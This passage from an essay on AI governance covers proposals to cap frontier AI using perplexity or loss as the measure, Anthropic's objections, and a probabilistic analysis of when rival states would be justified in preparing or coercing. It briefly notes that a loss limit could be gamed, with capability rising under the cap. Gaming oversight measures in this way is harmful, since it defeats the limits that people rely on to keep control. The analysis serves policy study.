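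AI companies have started to discuss limits of their own. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

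Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair worry if companies can raise the limits when they like. But even a movable limit could be useful to a foreign government if companies had to announce each step before taking it.

Any limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. The model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be part of a word). The loss is the average of −log(probability) for the words that actually come next, and

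perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, accepting that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. A commenter on that article from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, isn't sure perplexity is the right metric but prefers it to measuring computing power, because much of the progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

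Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss does not register this later training, so a company could stay under the limit while its models kept getting more useful.

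These limits would leave a larger gap for rival governments, because they would bind only companies and measure only text prediction. A country could respect a perplexity limit and still automate its factories with models it already had. A treaty aimed at an industrial explosion would also need to cover physical things such as robots, power plants and chip factories, which are easier to count than algorithms but have many ordinary uses. Even the Montreal Protocol took more than three and a half years to come into force, so negotiators who waited for evidence of a surge would probably finish too late.

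### If the surge never comes

Many economists expect no explosive growth at all, so a rival that acts early may be acting against nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another country is about to surge. The rival's warning signs appear in 90% of real surges, but also in 10% of cases without one. When the signs appear, the chance of a real surge is

(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

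Half of all warnings would be false. Under the earlier assumptions, a 50% chance that a warning is true does not justify a war that destroys 20% of the stake, even if the surge would run to three doublings. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise that probability to 90%. A short wait for more evidence is therefore very valuable if the new evidence is independent, but a second agency relying on the same informant as the first would add little.

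How much evidence a rival needs depends on what it plans to do. If an action costs C whether or not the surge comes, and avoids a loss of B if it does, the action is worthwhile when the probability of a surge is above C/B. Drafting emergency laws and agreeing plans with allies might cost 1 and avoid a loss of 20, so a 5% chance would be enough. A war that cost 40 and avoided a loss of 50 would need an 80% chance. These numbers are invented, but war does require a much higher probability than preparation. If the surge never came, factories built for it would still be useful, while a war would leave nothing comparable.

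Limits on growth are unusual in that they would do little harm if explosive growth turned out to be impossible. They would never bind, and the countries would have lost only some privacy and the money spent on inspections. Limits on AI capability have a greater downside, because they could delay medical and scientific advances even if factories never began to build other factories.

Mistaken coercion could also bring about the danger it was meant to prevent. A country that suffered a blockade or sabotage because of a false forecast would have good reason to arm, disperse its industry and stop publishing its figures. Its rivals would then find the next warning harder to check.
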